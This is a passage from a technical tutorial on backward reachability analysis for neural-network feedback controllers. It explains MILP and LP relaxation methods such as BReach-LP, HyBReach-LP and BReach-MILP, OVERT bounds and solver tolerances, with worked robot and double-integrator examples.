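If d = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0. Together with the first it forces y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which holds because z ≥ l. If d = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, the first requires z ≥ 0, and the third holds because z ≤ r. So d switches the neuron on or off, and the constraints allow only pairs (z, y) with y = max(0, z). A stable neuron needs no binary variable, since a single equation describes it.

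Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) prove this equivalence in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* and use it to verify image classifiers. The inequalities are called a "big-M" formulation, after the large constants that switch a constraint off. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes this as the most widely used encoding for ReLU networks.

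For a whole controller, the program contains the four inequalities for each unstable neuron and the affine equations that connect the layers. With the constraints x⁺ ∈ T and x ∈ R̄ added, minimising and maximising each state variable gives a box, as before.

### The domain must still be bounded

The encoding needs finite values of l and r, so it needs a bounded set of states. Choosing different linear inequalities wouldn't avoid this, because changing d from 1 to 0 only shifts their constants. If the constraints with d = 1 allowed every pair (z, z) with z ≥ 0, they would allow unlimited movement in the direction (1, 1), and so would the constraints with d = 0. Starting from the valid pair (−1, 0), that movement reaches (1, 2), which is invalid because ReLU(1) = 1.

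The analyst therefore still has to compute R̄ or justify a state region X first. If the domain leaves out part of P, the resulting box will still leave out that part.

The ranges also have to be valid. Suppose z can be as low as −1, but the code uses l = −0.999. At z = −1, setting d = 0 requires 0 ≤ y ≤ −0.001, and setting d = 1 requires 0 ≤ y ≤ −1. Neither is possible, so the program drops that state without any warning.

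With a valid domain, looseness no longer affects the final answer, at least in exact arithmetic, though it still changes how much computation the solver needs.

### Solving the one-variable loop

The loop is x⁺ = x + u with π(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x−1) − 1 and target [−1, 1]. On R̄ = [−2, 2], the first neuron's input ranges over [−1, 3] and the second's over [−3, 1]. With outputs h₁ and h₂, the encoding is

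h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x + 1, h₁ ≤ 3d₁, h₁ ≤ x + 2 − d₁,

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x − 1, h₂ ≤ d₂, h₂ ≤ x + 2 − 3d₂,

together with u = h₁ − h₂ − 1, −1 ≤ x + u ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x ≤ 2. The two binaries allow four patterns:

| d₁ | d₂ | States | Next state | Reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 ≤ x ≤ −1 | x − 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 2x | if −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | x + 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | none | | no |

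Only one pattern is feasible, and the two MILPs return −0.5 and 0.5, the exact ends of P.

To maximise x without trying every pattern, a solver usually starts by letting d₁ and d₂ take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the MILP into an LP, called the root relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with the triangle between its upper line and the two lower lines 0 and z. The optimum is 6/7 ≈ 0.857, the same as in the first pass of BReach-LP, and the solution has d₂ = 5/7.

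Since d₂ cannot be 5/7, the solver branches on it, solving one LP with d₂ = 0 and one with d₂ = 1. With d₂ = 0, the second neuron is off, so x + h₁ − 1 ≤ 1. Because h₁ ≥ x + 1, this gives 2x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 0.5. Setting d₁ = 1 attains this value. With d₂ = 1, the next state equals h₁, which must be at most 1 and at least 2, so this branch is infeasible. The solver therefore proves that the maximum is 0.5 after three LPs, including the initial relaxation.

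The domain affects the bound at the root but not the final answer:

| Domain | Bound on \|x\| at the root | Binary variables | Final bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1000, 1000] | 333.6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| [−10, 10] | 3.55 | 2 | 0.5 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.857 | 2 | 0.5 |
| [−0.857, 0.857] | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both neurons are unstable on each of the first three domains, and the solver needs the same three LPs each time. In larger networks, a loose domain makes more neurons unstable and weakens the bounds that the solver uses to discard branches.

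The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, whereas CROWN can use only one. In the earlier example, repeated shrinking stalled at [−2, 2] because CROWN kept using the lower line 0. The root relaxation alone gives the correct upper end, 4/3.

A neuron with several inputs leaves more slack at the root. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) uses the example z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 0), z is −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0, but the relaxed inequalities allow any output up to 0.25, because they depend only on z and −0.5 is halfway between its minimum of −1.5 and its maximum of 0.5. The tightest convex relaxation uses the individual inputs and allows only 0 there. Branching eventually removes this slack, but according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), big-M relaxations can be poor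 enough to make solvers converge slowly, and their strength depends heavily on the constants.

### How branch and bound grows

Branch and bound repeats these steps on larger programs, splitting on binary variables instead of regions of the domain. The solver drops a branch if its LP is infeasible or if the LP's bound is no better than a solution already found. Otherwise it creates two new branches, one with another binary variable fixed to 0 and one with it fixed to 1.

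In the worst case, N unstable neurons have 2ᴺ activation patterns, or about a billion for N = 30. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so exponential growth is probably unavoidable in general.

For controllers with few inputs, however, most patterns can't occur. With two state variables, each neuron in the first layer changes state along a line in the plane, and ten lines divide the plane into at most 56 regions, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. A second layer of ten neurons can divide each region into at most 56 parts, and so can a third, so a network with three such layers has at most 56³ = 175,616 feasible patterns out of about a billion. The solver doesn't start with a list of these patterns, so it may explore some impossible ones before an LP rules them out.

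Tjeng and colleagues measured what determines the solving time for classifiers of handwritten digits, using the same size of perturbation throughout:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
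| One hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The first two networks have the same architecture, but the one with more unstable neurons took almost 40 times longer to verify. The largest network took less time than the smallest. But the number of unstable neurons isn't the only factor. For the smallest network, the verifier could not rule out any of the wrong labels in advance, so it had more to check.

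The same paper tested the effect of a loose domain. The verifier normally computes each neuron's range over the small set of perturbed images. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the ranges over all valid images and imposed the smaller set only afterwards, the mean time for the first network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, and the mean number of branches rose from about 2 to 650. Replacing l and r with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and r, raised the mean time to 4,598 seconds, most of it spent computing the ranges.

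Computing tighter ranges also takes time, so the method begins with interval arithmetic, which is fast but crude. It solves an LP for a range only if the sign of the neuron's input is still uncertain. Using LPs from the start took 7.8 seconds per image, more than twice as long, and did not reduce the number of branches.

### Piecewise-linear bounds for nonlinear dynamics

For linear dynamics, the encoding above is enough. Rober and colleagues developed BReach-MILP for nonlinear dynamics, where an LP can't represent the motion of the system exactly either. Their ground robot has position (p_x, p_y), and its network chooses a speed v and a heading θ:

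p_x⁺ = p_x + v cos θ, p_y⁺ = p_y + v sin θ.

The method encloses these functions with OVERT, a tool that Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) built for forward analysis. OVERT first rewrites each formula as a chain of additions and functions of one variable. For a product, it shifts both factors to positive ranges and then uses xy = exp(log x + log y), so v cos θ becomes a cosine, two logarithms and an exponential.

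It then encloses each one-variable function between two piecewise-linear functions. Where the function curves upwards, straight segments between points on the curve form an upper bound, and tangents form a lower bound. Where it curves downwards, the segments form the lower bound and the tangents the upper bound. For x² on [0, 2], one segment from end to end lies up to 1 above the curve. Two segments that meet at x = 1 reduce the largest gap to 0.25, and four of equal width reduce it to 0.0625.

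OVERT places the joints where they minimise the area between the bound and the curve. For the segments, the slope of the curve at each joint then equals the slope of the line between the two neighbouring joints. A numerical error in a joint's position loosens the bound slightly but does not invalidate it, because any segment between two points on a convex curve lies on or above the curve.

OVERT writes these bounds with max and min functions, which the MILP encodes with additional binary variables. The dynamics can therefore require branching even when every neuron is stable. Using more segments tightens the bounds but makes the program harder to solve.

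### BReach-MILP step by step

For one time step, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Use OVERT to enclose the dynamics over all states in X and all controls in U.
2. Solve two MILPs per state variable, without the network, to get a box R̄ around the backreachable set.
3. Run OVERT again over R̄ and U.
4. Encode the network over R̄ with binary variables, using the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues.
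5. Solve two MILPs per state variable, with the next state in T and the current state in R̄. The optimal values are the sides of P̄.

Step 3 helps because the bounds tighten as the domain shrinks. For x², halving the width of the domain reduces the gap under a single segment by a factor of four, or the same accuracy can be reached with fewer segments.

For the ground robot, however, step 3 as printed can't tighten the bounds, because the nonlinear terms depend only on v and θ, and both runs of OVERT use the same control limits. Bounding the network's outputs over R̄ with CROWN and using those ranges in step 3 could tighten the bounds.

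Control limits matter more here than in the linear case. If the network's output leaves U, R̄ may miss part of P, and the bounds on the dynamics may also be invalid at that output.

### What is exact

The network encoding adds no error. Rober and colleagues identify two remaining sources of slack, the bounds on the dynamics and the box.

With linear dynamics, the box is the only approximation left, so the result is the smallest box around the part of P in the domain. This box can still be much larger than P. For the double integrator with the braking controller, an MILP returns the same box as the LP, with area 5, although P has area 1.25.

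With an exact encoding of the controller, the solution can also identify a state that actually enters the target. In the one-variable loop, the MILP's extreme state, 0.5, moves to exactly 1, which is in the target, while the LP's extreme state, 0.857, doesn't enter the target under the real network. With nonlinear dynamics, even the MILP's extreme state may not enter the target, because OVERT's bounds allow next states that the true dynamics don't produce. Simulating one step from that state shows whether it does.

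MILPs are also useful for forward analysis and for showing that a system reaches its goal. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) presents OvertPoly, which follows a nonlinear loop forward using MILPs for both the network and bounds on the dynamics. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) uses MILPs to under-approximate backward sets for nonlinear loops, and these under-approximations can be used to certify goal-reaching. FABRIC also computes under-approximations of backward sets.

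### The ground robot that turned around

Rober and colleagues tested BReach-MILP on a nonlinear version of the obstacle scenario where forward analysis fails. The obstacle is at the origin and the robot starts to its left. The controller has three hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons each and was trained on about a million samples to imitate a formula for speed and heading.

The algorithm worked backwards nine steps from the obstacle. None of the boxes overlapped the starting set, so the controller is safe from those starting states over nine steps. Rober and colleagues do not report how long this took.

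For the linear version of the robot, the boxes had stayed close to the obstacle. Here they moved steadily to the right, along the positive x-axis, which was unexpected because the robot should already have passed the obstacle there and be driving away. When Rober and colleagues sampled states from the first box and simulated one step, some of the samples did enter the obstacle.

They traced the problem to the way the network represents headings. The training data used angles from 0 to 2π, and both 0 and 2π point right. Just above the positive x-axis, the desired heading is slightly more than 0, and just below it is slightly less than 2π. A ReLU network is continuous, so as the position crosses the axis, its output has to pass through every angle between these two values, including π. A robot with heading π drives left, towards the obstacle.

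The linear robot doesn't have this problem because its network outputs velocity components instead of an angle. Using angles from −π to π would only move the jump to the negative x-axis, where the robot starts. According to Rober and colleagues, the sets would then extend to the left and overlap the starting set, and the system would be unsafe.

The experiment certifies one starting set and reveals a fault elsewhere. More training data wouldn't remove the fault. A closer fit would steepen the transition and narrow the strip of dangerous states, making the strip harder to find by random simulation.

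### Stopping the solver early

An MILP solver keeps two numbers while it works. When it maximises a state variable, the best solution is the largest value it has found so far, and the proven bound is a value that it has shown no feasible state can exceed. The true maximum lies between them. In the one-variable loop, suppose the solver begins with the state 0 as an easy guess:

| Work done | Best solution | Proven bound |
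|---|---|---|
| Root LP | 0 | 0.857 |
| Root LP and branch d₂ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.857 |
| All three LPs | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a time limit stops the solver after the first row, the upper side of P̄ must be set to 0.857. Using 0 instead would exclude the state 0.45, which moves to 0.9, inside the target. In the second row, the best solution found is already optimal, but the solver hasn't proved it.

When minimising, the analyst needs the proven lower bound, which Gurobi, the solver that Rober and colleagues used, stores in `ObjBound`. `ObjVal` holds the objective value of the best solution found. The two can differ even when a run finishes normally, because by default Gurobi stops when their relative difference is below 0.01%, so code should always read `ObjBound`.

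If the solver times out without finding a feasible state, one may still exist. If it also has no useful bound, the analyst can keep the corresponding side of R̄.

Time limits thus reduce tightness but not soundness. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier, which could settle every question given enough time, behaves like an incomplete one under a time limit.

### Rounding error

As in BReach-LP, the proven bound holds only up to the solver's numerical tolerance, so a reported maximum can be slightly below the true one.

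For a single LP, there is a rigorous correction. Along with the solution, a solver returns a multiplier for each constraint, and any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound on the maximum if the final calculation is exact. The INVPROP example used such a bound for the one-variable loop on [−2, 2], valid for every γ ≥ 0:

x ≤ x + γ(1.5 − 1.75x).

The best multiplier is 4/7. Suppose the solver returns the rounded value 0.5714 and reports a maximum of 0.8571. This is slightly below the true maximum of 6/7 = 0.857142…, so using it would cut off a thin slice. Substituting γ = 0.5714 into the inequality gives

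x ≤ 0.8571 + 0.00005x,

and since x ≤ 2, the right-hand side is at most 0.8572. This is a valid bound, and it needs only a few multiplications that a program can do in exact arithmetic or with every result rounded outwards. The correction relies on the bounded domain, because without a limit on x the leftover term 0.00005x could be arbitrarily large.

Multipliers can also confirm that an LP is infeasible. In the branch d₂ = 1, adding the constraints h₁ ≤ 1, h₁ ≥ x + 1 and x ≥ 1, each with multiplier 1, gives the contradiction 1 ≥ 2. An analyst can check every cell discarded for infeasibility in the same way.

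An MILP is harder to check than an LP because its bound depends on every branch, and solvers don't normally return the multipliers for all of them. For a small controller, the analyst's own code could do the branching and correct each LP's bound. Some solvers use exact rational arithmetic, but they are much slower. Analysts usually compromise by widening every side of the box by a margin well above the solver's tolerance. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prove that the box is valid, because the possible error grows with the size of the domain and of the coefficients.

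The inputs to the program need similar care. The code should round l down and r up, and Sidrane and colleagues shift OVERT's upper bounds up and its lower bounds down by a small constant so that floating-point errors don't invalidate them. The real controller also runs in floating-point arithmetic, so its outputs differ slightly from those of the ideal network. Allowing a small disturbance on u can cover the difference.

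Binary variables create another problem when the domain is very loose. By default, Gurobi accepts a value within 0.00001 of 0 or 1 as an integer. If the domain for the one-variable loop is about ±1,000,000, the second neuron has r ≈ 1,000,000. With d₂ = 0.00001, the solver treats the neuron as off, but the constraint h₂ ≤ r·d₂ lets it output up to 10. The program can then accept states up to about 5.5 instead of 0.5. The larger box is still safe for obstacle avoidance, but it is no longer exact.

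### Hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes represent P itself instead of a box around it. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope adds directions whose factors must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations that all the factors must satisfy. Each choice of the binary factors gives one convex piece, so the set can have many pieces and need not be convex.

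*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses them for loops in which both the plant model and the controller are recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. Earlier work from the same group treats feedforward controllers. The method builds the set of all pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to, keeps the pairs whose second state lies in the target, and then discards the second state. These operations only rearrange matrices, and the result is exactly the backward set within the chosen domain. For the braking controller, this approach would give the slanted band with area 1.25.

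The exact description gets more complicated with each unstable ReLU, which adds one binary factor, four continuous factors and three equations. By these counts, describing the interval [−0.5, 0.5] for the one-variable loop takes two binary factors, ten continuous factors and seven equations. The method postpones the search until it checks whether the set overlaps the starting states, which still requires an MILP.

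It also needs a bounded domain in advance, often the whole state region X, which makes many neurons unstable. Zhang and Xu generally prefer forward analysis for safety checks because the starting set is usually much smaller than X. If that check fails, they use the backward set to find which starting states cause the failure.

### Encoding only some neurons exactly

To limit the number of binary factors, Zhang and Xu score each unstable neuron by the area of its triangle, −lr/2. The N_b neurons with the highest scores, across all layers and time steps, keep their binary factors, and the others get the triangle relaxation. The resulting set always contains the true one, can only shrink as N_b increases, and is exact once N_b covers all unstable neurons.

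The same idea works in an MILP if some of the d's can take any value between 0 and 1. In the one-variable loop, both neurons have a score of 1.5. If only the second has a binary variable, the result is [−0.857, 0.5], where the upper end is exact and the lower end is unchanged.

The score measures how loose each neuron's relaxation is but ignores how strongly the neuron affects the next state, so a neuron with a large triangle and a tiny output weight would still use up a binary variable. The gap formula in BernBRS accounts for this by multiplying each neuron's gap by the output's sensitivity to that neuron. Zhang and Xu note that their method can use other rankings.

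Their main example has four state variables and at most nine unstable neurons over five steps, so it shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence about larger controllers. A time limit on an MILP solver has a similar effect to a limit on N_b, and it lets the solver decide where to branch as it runs. A fixed N_b has the advantage that the size of the set is known in advance.

### Choosing between LP and MILP

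An MILP can help only if the controller's relaxation causes a significant part of the slack, which sampling can test. With linear dynamics, the MILP's box must contain every sampled state that the network sends into the target, and it can't be larger than the LP's box P̄ on the same domain. If the box around the samples already nearly fills P̄, the exact encoding can barely tighten it. This is the case for the braking controller, where it would be better to split the domain or optimise in other directions.

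If there is a substantial gap, the next step is to count the unstable neurons on the current domain using CROWN's ranges. If there are none, the LP is already exact. If there are a few dozen or fewer, as for every controller in the linear experiments of Rober and colleagues, an MILP with a time limit is worth trying, because the proven bound remains valid even if the solver reaches the limit. There is no published cutoff, and solve times for image classifiers don't transfer directly to controllers with a handful of inputs. For networks with hundreds of unstable neurons, solving LPs over many cells is safer.

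It usually makes sense to run the LPs before the MILP. In the one-variable loop, one round of LPs leaves the MILP with no binary variables. On larger controllers, a few rounds should reduce the number of binaries before the solver starts branching. Cells that the LPs prove infeasible need no MILP.

If the dynamics are nonlinear, their piecewise-linear bounds require binary variables regardless of the controller. The network can then be encoded exactly in the same MILP or replaced with CROWN's affine bounds, which remove the network's binaries and may be good enough if the dynamics cause most of the slack. Tanh and other smooth activation functions have no exact encoding of this kind. For these, an analyst can enclose each neuron between piecewise-linear bounds, as OVERT does for the dynamics, or use the LP method if the dynamics are linear.

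## Chaining one-step sets and reading the safety verdict

A one-step box is not enough for a robot that starts five steps away from an obstacle. Let Pₖ be the set of states from which the loop enters the target T after exactly k steps, so P₁ is the one-step set P. Every state in P₂ moves into P₁ and then into T, so the analyst can work backwards one step at a time.

### BReach-LP over several steps

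BReach-LP starts with P̄₀ = T. For each k from 1 to the horizon τ, it draws a box around P̄ₖ₋₁ and uses that box as the target, because an LP needs a convex target and a union of cells may not be convex. It then repeats the one-step procedure with a new backreachable box, new cells and new CROWN bounds to get P̄ₖ.

If P̄ₖ₋₁ contains Pₖ₋₁, then P̄ₖ contains Pₖ. This is because every state in Pₖ moves into P̄ₖ₋₁, so the one-step proof applies with P̄ₖ₋₁ in place of T.

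The slack also carries over. In the one-variable loop, where x⁺ = x + u, the network clips x to [−1, 1] and T = [−1, 1], states near 0 double at every step, so P₁ = [−0.5, 0.5] and P₂ = [−0.25, 0.25]. On an undivided domain, BReach-LP returns [−0.857, 0.857] for the first step, which becomes the target for the second. The second step then flags 0.7 as dangerous, because the relaxed controller can move it to 0.81, inside the new target. But 0.81 is a false alarm, since the real network moves it to 1.62, outside T. The second box is [−0.727, 0.727], almost three times as long as P₂.

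Using boxes adds to the problem. For the double integrator with the braking controller, P₁ is a slanted band, and the box around it has four times its area. Any state that leads into a corner of that box counts as dangerous at the second step, even with perfect bounds on the controller. Rober and colleagues call this build-up the wrapping effect. A box may tightly bound the states that reach the previous box but only loosely bound the states that end up in T.

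### Constraining the whole trajectory

ReBReach-LP reduces this build-up with a second pass. It first runs BReach-LP over the whole horizon and keeps all the boxes. Then, for each k from 2 to τ, it does the following:

1. Split the box P̄ₖ into cells and run CROWN on each cell. P̄ₖ is usually much smaller than the backreachable box that the first pass used, so the bounds are tighter.
2. Solve two LPs per state variable for each cell, with the states and controls of all k remaining steps as unknowns. Each intermediate state must lie in the box from the first pass for its step, each control must satisfy affine bounds that hold on that box, and the last state must lie in T.

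A state now counts as dangerous only if some sequence of allowed controls takes it through every intermediate box and into T. This keeps every state in Pₖ, because the real trajectory from each one satisfies all the constraints.

In the one-variable loop, both neurons are stable on the boxes from the first pass, so the affine bounds reduce to u = x. The two-step LP then requires 4x to lie between −1 and 1, which gives exactly P₂ = [−0.25, 0.25].

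ReBReach-LP's second pass starts at k = 2, so the box for one step back stays at [−0.857, 0.857], as BReach-LP computed it. The two methods therefore give the same answer to a one-step question. One more round, using DRIP's domain refinement, would tighten that box to [−0.5, 0.5].

The conference paper's pseudocode for ReBReach-LP reuses the first step's variable when it gathers the results of later steps. An implementation should instead start each step with an empty set and add every cell's box to it.

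HyBReach-LP gets most of the benefit in a single pass. It works backwards like BReach-LP and relaxes the controller over cells of the backreachable box, but its LPs already contain the whole trajectory to T. After each step, it encloses the result in one box, runs CROWN once over that box and stores the bounds for later steps.

In the one-variable loop, without any splitting, the three methods give these bounds on |x|:

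| Steps back | Exact | BReach-LP | HyBReach-LP | ReBReach-LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.727 | 0.525 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.609 | 0.280 | 0.125 |

HyBReach-LP is looser than ReBReach-LP because it relaxes the controller for the current step over the larger backreachable box.

With n state variables, r cells per step and a horizon of τ steps, BReach-LP and HyBReach-LP each solve 2nrτ LPs, not counting those for the backreachable boxes. ReBReach-LP solves 2nr(2τ − 1), almost twice as many. The trajectory constraints also make the LPs larger. For the quadrotor, with six state variables and three controls, an LP six steps back has 54 unknowns, while one in BReach-LP has nine.

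### The double-integrator comparison

Rober and colleagues compared the three algorithms in the longer paper on the double integrator, using a controller with two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons. The error is again the excess area of the computed box over the tightest box around the true set, divided by the area of the tightest box. They estimated the tightest box by simulating many random states. An error of 0 means the computed box is as small as possible, and an error of 24.5 means it has 25.5 times the smallest possible area.

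| Algorithm | Error at the final step | Time, original code | Time, improved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 1.540 s | 0.855 s |
| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 2.243 s | 0.838 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 3.410 s | 1.425 s |

The improved code reuses compiled LPs and applies SkipLP. With these changes, HyBReach-LP takes about as long as BReach-LP and has about a fifth of its error, so there is little reason to use BReach-LP over several steps. ReBReach-LP cuts the error by a further 37% but takes 1.7 times as long. Rober and colleagues chose HyBReach-LP as their default.

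Rober and colleagues' 2022 conference paper gives different errors for the same system and controller. It reports 21.96 for BReach-LP and 2.74 for ReBReach-LP, with times of 1.349 and 3.383 seconds. Both papers show an 88% reduction in error, so the conclusion is the same. A new estimate of the tightest box would not fully explain the change, because it would scale both computed areas by the same factor, while the reported errors imply an increase of 11% for one and 6% for the other. The conference paper also reverses the subtraction in the error formula, which would make every error negative.

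These numbers are end-of-horizon errors for one controller and one target. They are weak evidence about a single step, where the three algorithms differ only in how they split the domain.

### Why more cells stop helping

On the double integrator, even a grid of 100 × 100 cells leaves some error at the final step. Rober and colleagues attribute this remaining error to the bounds that the LPs use for the later parts of the trajectory.

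When HyBReach-LP computes P̄₁, it uses separate tight bounds on the controller for each cell. When it computes P̄₂, the trajectory can pass through any part of P̄₁, so the LP uses a single pair of affine bounds that holds on all of it. This pair is looser than the bounds for the individual cells. Keeping the tighter bounds would require a separate LP for every combination of cells along the trajectory, which is up to 248,832 combinations with 12 cells per step and five steps.

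The braking controller shows the effect on a single state. The obstacle covers positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. A mass at position 4.8 with velocity 0.5 brakes to a stop at 5.05 and stays there, outside the obstacle. Suppose the program splits the current backreachable box so finely that its bounds on the first control are exact. The LP then places the mass at 5.05 with velocity 0, which lies inside the box P̄₁. But the control bounds over the whole of P̄₁ allow a control of −0.1 at velocity 0, which moves the mass to position 5 with velocity −0.1, inside the obstacle. The starting state therefore satisfies all the constraints, and no further splitting at the second step can exclude it.

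Rober and colleagues replaced the boxes with minimum-area rotated rectangles and used up to 100 guided cells. The error still levelled off above zero, even though they measured it against the tightest rotated rectangle. A set that matched Pₖ exactly would remove this remaining error, but any set that is too large, combined with inexact bounds on the controller, can allow trajectories like the one above.

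### Splitting the target set

The bounds for later steps get tighter if the boxes on which they must hold get smaller. HyBReach-LP+ achieves this by splitting the target:

1. Divide T into pieces that together cover it.
2. Run HyBReach-LP on each piece separately, over the whole horizon.
3. At each step, take the union of the boxes for all pieces.

Every state that enters T enters at least one piece, so the union still contains Pₖ. Each piece has its own chain of boxes, which are usually much smaller than the boxes for the whole target.

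In the braking example, we can split the obstacle by velocity into [−0.25, −0.05], [−0.05, 0.05] and [0.05, 0.25]. Only velocities between −1.05 and 1.05 can lead into the middle piece. Over that range, CROWN's bounds at velocity 0 limit the control to at most 0.025 in either direction, so a stationary mass at 5.05 gets no lower than 5.0375 and misses the obstacle. For the two outer pieces, cutting the cells at velocities −1 and 1 restricts the previous speed to between 1.05 and 1.25, which rules out a stationary mass. The LPs therefore exclude the trajectory that caused the false alarm. A box drawn around the remaining states may still cover that trajectory's starting point, but smaller target pieces also reduce this overapproximation.

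Splitting only the target works poorly because the size of the backreachable box also depends on the control limits. For the double integrator with control limits of ±1, shrinking the target to a single point would only reduce the box's area from 5 to 2, and CROWN would still have to bound the controller over that whole area at once. HyBReach-LP+ therefore splits both sets. Splitting the backreachable box tightens the bounds for the current step, and splitting the target keeps the bounds for later steps tight.

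Rober and colleagues tested this on the double integrator with the same controller and a horizon of five steps. They averaged the final error over five target sets placed at random along the positive position axis. Three of their settings show the pattern:

| Target pieces | Cells per step | LPs for five steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 2,880 | error stuck at the floor |
| 4 (2 × 2) | 4 | 320 | still a visible gap |
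| 16 (4 × 4) | 9 | 2,880 | error close to zero |

The LP counts come from Rober and colleagues' formula, which multiplies the HyBReach-LP count by the number of target pieces. The first and last settings solve the same number of LPs, so the improvement comes from how the program divides them. For equal computing time, they report that combining both kinds of splitting gives an error nearly ten times smaller than either kind alone. With the target held at 2 × 2 pieces, adding cells eventually stopped reducing the error, at a lower floor than before, and getting below that floor took a finer split of the target.

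The experiment has only two state variables. With six, halving the target in every direction gives 64 pieces, each with its own chain of cells, so a uniform split would quickly require too much computation. Rober and colleagues suggest that dividing the target more selectively could help, as existing methods do for starting sets in forward analysis.

### Several steps in one mixed-integer program

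A mixed-integer program can encode the controller exactly at every step of the trajectory, which removes the floor for linear dynamics. But it needs a copy of the network for each step, so a controller with 40 neurons could need up to 200 binary variables for five steps.

In the literature, a *symbolic* computation covers several steps with one program, while a *concrete* computation uses only the previous box at each step. BReach-MILP is concrete. Rober and colleagues also tried following every three concrete steps with one symbolic step. The symbolic boxes were visibly tighter, although all the boxes became looser further back in time, partly because the true sets became less rectangular.

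Akinwande and colleagues combine the concrete and symbolic methods differently for nonlinear systems. They first run the concrete method over all the steps, then use each resulting box as the domain for its step in the symbolic program. This resembles the second pass of ReBReach-LP. The smaller domains tighten the bounds on the dynamics and can make some neurons stable.

### Reading the verdict

Let I be the set of possible starting states. If I does not overlap T or any of the boxes P̄₁, …, P̄_τ, the system cannot enter T within τ steps, because a trajectory that enters T after k steps must start in Pₖ, which lies inside P̄ₖ. Akinwande and colleagues state the condition in the same form, including step 0, which is the target itself.

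Two boxes are disjoint if their intervals for at least one state variable don't overlap. A sharper check avoids the slack from drawing a box around the result. The analyst adds the constraint x ∈ I to the LPs for each cell and tests whether any of them is feasible. If none is, no state in I can reach T in that number of steps.

Suppose the mass with the braking controller starts at a position between 5.4 and 5.6 with a velocity between 0.9 and 1.1. This set lies inside the one-step box, so the first check fails. But under the LP constraints, any state that enters the obstacle must satisfy p + 0.55v ≤ 5.0625, and here p + 0.55v is at least 5.895. The sharper check therefore shows that the set is safe for one step.

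If I does overlap a box, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain states that really reach T or consist only of slack. Loose bounds can therefore suggest a violation in a safe system, which Rober's (2025) doctoral thesis proposal, *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops*, identifies as their main drawback. The analyst can then sample states from the overlap and simulate them. A simulated trajectory that enters T shows that the model is unsafe. If no sample enters T, the analyst can tighten the boxes and check again.

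It makes sense to tighten only the steps where the overlap occurs. Rober describes a tool called CARV that does this for forward analysis. It uses the safety constraint to decide where to refine, and limits how many steps each symbolic computation can cover. He tested it on three systems. A fixed schedule of concrete and symbolic steps took about as long as CARV but failed to verify any of them. On a six-variable quadrotor, CARV succeeded in 32 seconds, while splitting the starting set and a fully symbolic computation both failed. The idea doesn't depend on the direction of the analysis, so a backward version seems possible.

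A certificate covers only the steps in the horizon and the model that the analyst supplied, including the control limits and any assumed state region. It also covers only the instants when the model updates the state. For example, a robot whose position changes by at most 1 per step in each direction could move from (−1.1, 0.6) to (−0.6, 1.1) and cut the corner of a square obstacle that spans −1 to 1 in both directions, although both positions are outside it. If the robot moves in a straight line between updates, enlarging the obstacle by 0.5 on every side accounts for such crossings, because any step that crosses the original obstacle starts or ends within 0.5 of it in each direction.

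### The ground robot and the faulty controller

The linearised ground robot shows when the backward verdict is worth the extra computation. The target is a square around an obstacle at the origin, running from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. Rober and colleagues let the robot approach from the left and checked nine steps.

If all the starting positions lie above the horizontal axis, the robot always passes above the obstacle, and forward analysis certifies the controller as safe. If the starting set is instead a square of side 1 centred at (−5, 0), the robot can pass on either side. The forward method took 0.5 seconds on this set and couldn't certify the controller, because its boxes also covered the obstacle. BReach-LP took 2.35 seconds, and none of its boxes intersected the starting set, so the controller is safe for all nine steps. HyBReach-LP later gave the same result in 2.0 seconds with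 12 guided cells.

Splitting the starting set into an upper and a lower half fixes the forward method only if the cut follows the exact line where the network switches direction. In a trained network, that line rarely lies on the axis, and any cell that straddles it still contains starting points from which the robot goes each way.

A method that certified everything would pass the same test, so the experiment also needs a controller that should fail. Rober and colleagues retrained the network with a deliberate bug that steers states along the line y = −x towards the obstacle. In simulation, the robot reached the obstacle after six one-second steps. The fifth and sixth boxes from ReBReach-LP overlapped the starting set, so the method correctly did not certify the controller. The simulated collision confirms the sixth overlap. The fifth may occur because other starting states lead to a collision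 in five steps, or because the box is larger than the true set.

The faulty controller also shows why the horizon matters. An analysis that stopped after four steps would apparently have found no overlap and correctly certified the controller as safe for four steps, even though it collides on the sixth.

### When the computation can stop

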